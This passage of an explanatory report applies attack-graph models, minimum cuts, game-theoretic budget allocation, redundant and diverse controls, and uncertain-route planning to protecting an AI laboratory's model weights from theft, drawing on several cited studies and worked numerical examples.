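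The best plan is to check only the assets in a minimum cut. If the defender never checks some path, the intruder can use it safely. If the cut has more assets than necessary, some checks miss the intruder's path. When all paths share a single asset, every check affects the intruder's path, but with two assets on separate paths, only half of the checks do.

If several cuts are equally small, the defender should choose the one closest to the target, because a check stops only intruders who haven't yet gone past it. On the example laboratory's path from the laptop through the identity system, a check at the outbound link can stop an intruder in any of the four possible positions, while a check at the identity system can stop an intruder in only two of them.

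The proof assumes the intruder moves at the same random pace on every path. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* tested the game on two robots, and the calculated plan matched the proof for one of them. The other robot's attack paths differed in difficulty, and its best plan was not a cut, although it still did much better than checking everywhere. The paths to a laboratory's weights differ at least as much, since bribing an engineer and finding a new software flaw take very different amounts of time.

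The game partly allows for unmodeled paths. Because the intruder may start at any asset, the defender doesn't need to know how they got there. But the plan fails if an unknown route leads onward from there and avoids the asset the defender checks.

### Where spending reduces risk most

Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, reached a similar result for permanent controls. In the simplest version of their model, every attack step succeeds unless the defender spends money on it. The attacker chooses the path with the highest chance of success:

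chance of success on a path = e^−(total spending on the steps of that path)

A defender can do no better than to divide the whole budget equally among the steps of a minimum cut. If the smallest cut has N steps, there are N paths that share no step, by Menger's theorem. However a budget of B is divided, at least one of these paths gets B/N or less. Dividing it equally over the cut reaches this limit, because every path then gets at least B/N.

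*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) models the tracing of suspicious data through a computer as a game, and it also places the defender's checks on a minimum-cost cut. The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it looks, because in all of them the defender knows the complete graph.

In their proof, Abdallah and colleagues also assume that there is only one valuable target, that each unit of spending reduces the risk by the same proportion, and that all paths are equally easy before the defender spends anything. They also assume that an attacker who fails at any step is detected and removed, whereas a real thief can often try again.

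Even under these conditions, the result doesn't favor one cut over two. Spending 3 units on the step into the outbound link leaves the attacker a 5 percent chance. Splitting the 3 units evenly between that step and one just before it that every path also shares leaves the same chance, because spending along a path adds up. The only mistake in this model is to spend on steps that some attackers can avoid and not make up for it on the paths they would use instead. If no amount of money could reduce the failure rate of the link's control below, say, 2 percent, any money left over would be better spent on another cut.

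The models differ on where along a path to spend. In *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security*, Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2021) put the entire budget on the first of three assets in a row, because they also counted the loss of each asset on the way to the target. When they added a second entry point, the best plan split the money between the two entries. If the losses further in were large enough, part of the money went to the asset behind both. For a laboratory whose weights are worth far more than its laptops, their formula favors spending on that shared asset.

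### How people spend a security budget

Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, asked 145 students at Purdue University to defend a small attack graph. The graph had two routes, each two steps long, which joined before a final step that every attack had to use. Each student had 24 units of defense to divide among the five steps, and the best choice was to put all 24 on the final one. The students played ten rounds and learned after each whether the attack had succeeded. They were paid $5, plus a bonus if they had successfully defended the target in a randomly chosen round.

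Only 27 percent of the students spent their whole budget on the shared step. In another graph, spending on the step that connected two routes was never worthwhile, but only 29 percent spent nothing on it. Practice helped little, as average spending on the shared step in the first graph rose by only about one unit over the ten rounds. About 32 percent of the students improved, 41 percent showed no learning, and 27 percent got worse.

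Abdallah and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that people misjudge probabilities, which they describe with a standard formula from behavioral economics:

perceived chance = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here p is the true chance, and α is 1 for someone who judges it correctly. To someone with an α of 0.5, spending a quarter of a unit on an undefended step seems to cut the attacker's chance from 100 to 61 percent, but it actually cuts it to 78 percent. The first bit of spending on every step therefore seems more effective than it is. In the experiment's first graph, such a person would put 12 units on the shared step and 3 on each of the others, giving each path 18 units of protection instead of 24.

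The other explanation is that students habitually divide money among all the available options. The second graph tests for this, since misjudging probabilities alone would give them no reason to spend on the connecting step. Neither explanation fits the students who put fewer than 5 units on the shared step in the first graph, because even an equal division would have given it almost 5.

In simulations of an electricity system and an industrial control system, misjudged probabilities increased losses by up to 3.3 and 3.6 times respectively, while the habit of spreading protection increased them by up to 8 and 826 times. The 826 figure reflects the formula more than people's behavior, because when each unit of spending divides the risk by about 2.7, a path that loses 6.7 units of protection becomes more than 800 times as easy to attack.

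The students could see the whole graph, so spreading their defenses was an error in the experiment. It may be less of an error for a security team with an incomplete graph.

### Spreading when a step is missing

Suppose a team has 3 units to allocate across the experiment's first graph, and there may be a hidden step from the middle of either route straight to the target, bypassing the shared step. The table gives illustrative values for the attacker's chance of success, calculated with the formula of Abdallah and colleagues.

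| Spending plan | No hidden step | Hidden step exists |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 units on the shared step | 5% | 100% |
| 0.6 on each of the five steps | 17% | 55% |
| 1.8 on the shared step, 0.6 on the first step of each route | 9% | 55% |

Equal spreading beats full concentration if the chance of a hidden step is above about 20 percent. But the plan in the last row is at least as good as equal spreading whether or not there is a hidden step. Its spending on the first steps protects against the hidden step because those steps form a second cut. It also moves the money that equal spreading puts on the two inner steps to the shared step, where it does more good.

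The two-cut plan beats full concentration if the chance of a hidden step is above about 8 percent. A team with serious doubts about its graph should therefore fund a second complete cut instead of spreading its budget thinly across every asset. None of the three plans would help if the hidden step led directly from the attacker's starting point to the target.

### What a second cut adds

Suppose the control on the example laboratory's identity system fails against a particular thief with a probability of 5 percent, and the control on the signing key with a probability of 2 percent. The thief needs only one of them to fail. If the failures are independent, the pair fails with a probability of:

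1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9 percent

Suppose the laboratory adds a second cut at the outbound link, with a failure rate of 10 percent. Alone, this cut would be weaker than the pair, but the thief now has to get past both cuts. If they fail independently, the probability that the thief succeeds falls from 6.9 percent to 0.69 percent.

Independence is the weak point of this calculation. If there is a 2 percent chance of some event that defeats both cuts at once, the total rises to:

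0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0069 = 2.7 percent

| Defense | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Identity system and signing key | 6.9% |
| With an independent second cut | 0.7% |
| With a 2% chance of a shared failure | 2.7% |
| Then halving the second cut's failure rate | 2.3% |
| Halving the chance of a shared failure instead | 1.7% |

Once the laboratory has two cuts, removing what they have in common may do more good than strengthening either of them.

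A shared failure can come from an ordinary management decision. Suppose administrators change the limit on the outbound link by logging in through the identity system. A thief who defeats the identity system can then raise the limit. The second cut helps only against a thief who came through the signing key, so the probability that the defense fails is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 5.2 percent. The laboratory has spent 6 on the link and reduced its risk only from 6.9 to 5.2 percent. A hardware limit like the one described earlier would avoid this.

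### Controls from different suppliers

Two controls can also fail together because they share a software flaw. The draft SL5 standard of Thiergart and colleagues addresses this for connections between a laboratory's sites. Traffic would pass through at least two encryptors in series, which scramble data before it leaves the building. The encryptors would come from different suppliers, and an eavesdropper would have to defeat every one. This follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two".

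Suppose each supplier's encryptor has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. Two identical devices would still have a 5 percent chance of failing together, since one flaw opens both. For two unrelated devices, the chance would be 0.25 percent. But devices from different suppliers can still share a flaw. If both suppliers use the same encryption library, and that library has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both devices fail rises to about 1.2 percent.

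Using different products makes a break-in less likely when the attacker has to defeat both, but more likely when the attacker can choose which one to defeat. Suppose two entrances use the same login product, which has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets the attacker in. The attacker then has a 5 percent chance of getting in. If the entrances use two unrelated products, each with the same 5 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.8 percent. A laboratory should therefore prefer different products in successive layers, but it may be safer using the same well-tested product at every entrance within a layer.

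The US government catalog behind the SL5 draft recommends using diverse technologies to protect against shared failures, including those caused by attacks on suppliers, but warns that this adds complexity and more chances to make mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in a row could protect long-distance connections against attack by a state. That uncertainty is one reason the draft doesn't allow network connections between weight enclaves, although the rest of the laboratory's network may span several sites.

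### Counting the flaws an attacker needs

The k-zero-day score from the previous section, the number of different unknown flaws an attacker needs, measures layers without estimating probabilities.

To apply it to the example laboratory, we assume that a thief needs one unknown flaw to defeat each control and already knows how to take every other step. Each control uses different software unless the table shows otherwise.

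| Assets secured | Cost | Unknown flaws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system, signing key | 5 | 1 |
| Outbound link | 6 | 1 |
| Weights server | 7 | 1 |
| Laptop, vendor account, build system | 10 | 1 |
| Identity system, signing key, outbound link | 11 | 2 |
| Weights server, outbound link | 13 | 2, or 1 if both use the same software |
| Identity system, signing key, weights server, outbound link | 18 | 3 |

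All four single cuts score 1, although the most expensive costs twice as much as the cheapest. For 1 more than it costs to secure the laptop, vendor account and build system, the laboratory could buy a defense that scores 2. No defense that scores 2 costs less than 11, because no cheaper set includes two assets on every path. Securing the server and the link costs 13, but if they share a flaw, this scores no better than securing the pair that costs 5.

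The score treats all flaws as equally hard to find. Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, in *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, had earlier proposed a measure that gives each attack step a "resistance", meaning the effort it takes. Resistances along a path add up, while alternative paths combine like parallel wires in an electrical circuit:

1 / combined resistance = 1/r₁ + 1/r₂

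In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker can reach the target by three partly overlapping paths with resistances of 13, 16 and 23. The network has a resistance of 11.9, lower than any single path, because having more paths makes it easier for the attacker to succeed. A step can also have a lower resistance if the attacker has already used the same technique elsewhere. If two controls each have a resistance of 10, but the second takes only 1 once the attacker has defeated the first, the total is 11 instead of 20. This measure is more informative than a count, but someone has to supply the numbers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the information for doing so is limited.

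The k-zero-day score also leaves out routes that don't need an unknown flaw, such as the technician with the backup drive. If that route exists, a laboratory that scored 3 should have scored 0. The same is true if a supplier can install software on the weights server, or if a thief finds a recovery account whose password nobody has changed.

A score of 2 also becomes less valuable as attackers improve. If a thief has a one-in-ten chance of finding each flaw, a second independent layer reduces the thief's chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent. If AI systems raise the chance of finding each flaw to one in two, the second layer reduces the chance of success only from 50 percent to 25 percent.

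### Planning for uncertain routes

A defender can learn about missing routes from attacks. In an interdiction game, the defender blocks parts of a network and an opponent then takes the best remaining route. Suppose the defender starts with an incomplete graph and blocks every known path, then adds the route used in each successful attack and blocks again. If the controls work, each successful attack must use at least one step that was missing from the graph. The defender then knows about that step, so the number of successful attacks can't exceed the number of steps missing at the start.

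That may be acceptable for a shop that loses some stock each time, but a developer can't recall its weights after even one theft. The developer therefore has to learn from red teams, whose successful attacks reveal the same routes without the loss. It also has to be able to reconstruct what an attacker did. Microsoft never found out how the thieves got its signing key in 2023, so it couldn't have added that route to a graph.

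Other games, such as the one in *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks*, give the attacker a hidden step from the beginning. The defender has to decide which hidden steps are plausible and limit the model to those. If a hidden step could connect any two points, the attacker could go directly from their own computer to possession of the weights, and no number of layers would help.

Probabilistic hardening assigns a probability to each uncertain step in an attack to find the controls that most reduce the attacker's chance of success. *Security Optimization of Dynamic Networks with Probabilistic Graph Modeling and Linear Programming* (Almohri, Watson and colleagues, 2016) applies it to networks where the defender doesn't know which machines will be connected at any moment. Their software chooses where to place security products by solving a series of simpler linear problems. In tests with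 data from a real company's network, an infected mobile device inside the trusted area gave the attacker a preferred route to the target. The method relies on administrators' estimates of how well each product works.

*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) illustrates the calculation with a defender who can buy two of four controls. One control reduces the attacker's chance of success on a step to 10 percent, two reduce it to 20 percent, and the fourth reduces it to 50 percent. The strongest control leaves another path open, and only one of the two 20 percent controls protects that path. Buying it along with the strongest control limits the attacker's overall chance of success to 20 percent. If the defender buys the other 20 percent control instead, the attacker is certain to succeed.

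Buczkowski and colleagues applied their software to a utility company's control system. Scanning such systems can be dangerous; a simple network scan once made a robotic arm swing through 180 degrees. Engineers therefore supplied the system graph and the suspected attack paths. A laboratory could likewise ask its engineers which attack paths they suspect and give each one a probability.

Software that reports the probability of a successful attack would have to specify whether it means the chance that one particular route works or the chance that any route does. Suppose there are ten suspected routes, each with a 10 percent chance of existing, and any that exists is certain to work. Software that looks only at the most promising route would report a risk of 10 percent. But an attacker who can find out which routes exist will succeed if even one of them does. If the routes are independent,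 the chance of that is 65 percent.

### Recomputing the cut with suspected routes

A team can allow for missing routes without such software by adding them to the graph and seeing how the cheapest cut changes. Suppose the example laboratory's team suspects four additions, all of which have appeared in earlier sections:

- a flaw in the weights server that lets an outsider in directly
- a stored copy of the weights that a technician could carry out, which costs 3 to secure
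- a recovery account and a key-storage administrator's account that lead to the weights server, which cost 1 each to secure
- a supplier whose updates can change the identity system

Each suspicion may be right or wrong, so there are 16 possible graphs. The table gives the minimum cut in each, leaving aside two-person approval.

| Which suspicions are right | Number of graphs | Cheapest cut | Cost |
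|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Identity system, signing key | 5 |
| Only the stored copy | 1 | Identity system, signing key, stored copy | 8 |
| One or more of the others, but not the stored copy | 7 | Outbound link | 6 |
| One or more of the others, and the stored copy | 7 | Outbound link, stored copy | 9 |

The outbound link is in the cheapest cut in 14 of the 16 graphs, while the identity system and the signing key are in only two. This is a good reason to buy the link first if all 16 graphs are equally likely. But if each suspicion has only a 10 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the identity system and the signing key have a 73 percent chance of being in the cheapest cut.

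Even so, the link is the better first purchase, because mistakes about the pair cost more to correct. A team that buys the link spends 6 whether or not the server flaw, the supplier route or the problem with the two accounts turns out to be real. A team that buys the pair spends 5, plus 6 for the link if the server flaw or the supplier route is real, or plus 2 if only the two accounts are a problem. On average, it spends 6.3. The stored copy would add the same amount to both plans. Buying the link first costs less on average whenever each suspicion has more than about a 7.5 percent chance of being right, even without counting the harm from a theft in the meantime.

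With a budget of 14, the team might proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the cheapest cut in the graph it has, including any shared controls.
2. Ask people who didn't draw the graph to list routes it may have missed, such as recovery accounts, suppliers, old copies and keys that work in the wrong place.
3. Recalculate the cut for each combination of suspected routes, or for a random sample if there are too many.
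4. Buy the controls that keep appearing, giving more weight to likely routes and to mistakes that are expensive to correct. Here, that means the outbound link for 6.
5. Spend what it can on a second cut that doesn't share administrators, software or suppliers with the first. The identity system and the signing key cost 5.
6. Keep the remaining 3 for what red teams find, and recalculate after each discovery or major change to the network.

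The reserve is enough to close off the stored copy, the only suspected route that the link wouldn't close. The team in the previous section started with the pair and ended up making the same purchases. The pair is still useful as a second layer on the four original paths, but a team that starts with the link closes the server flaw before anyone discovers it.

A red team may also find an unsuspected route that costs more than 3 to close. The laboratory then has to find more money or stop using the system that creates the route. It should also treat the discovery as evidence that its list of suspected routes was too short, and extend the list before deciding how to spend the next budget.
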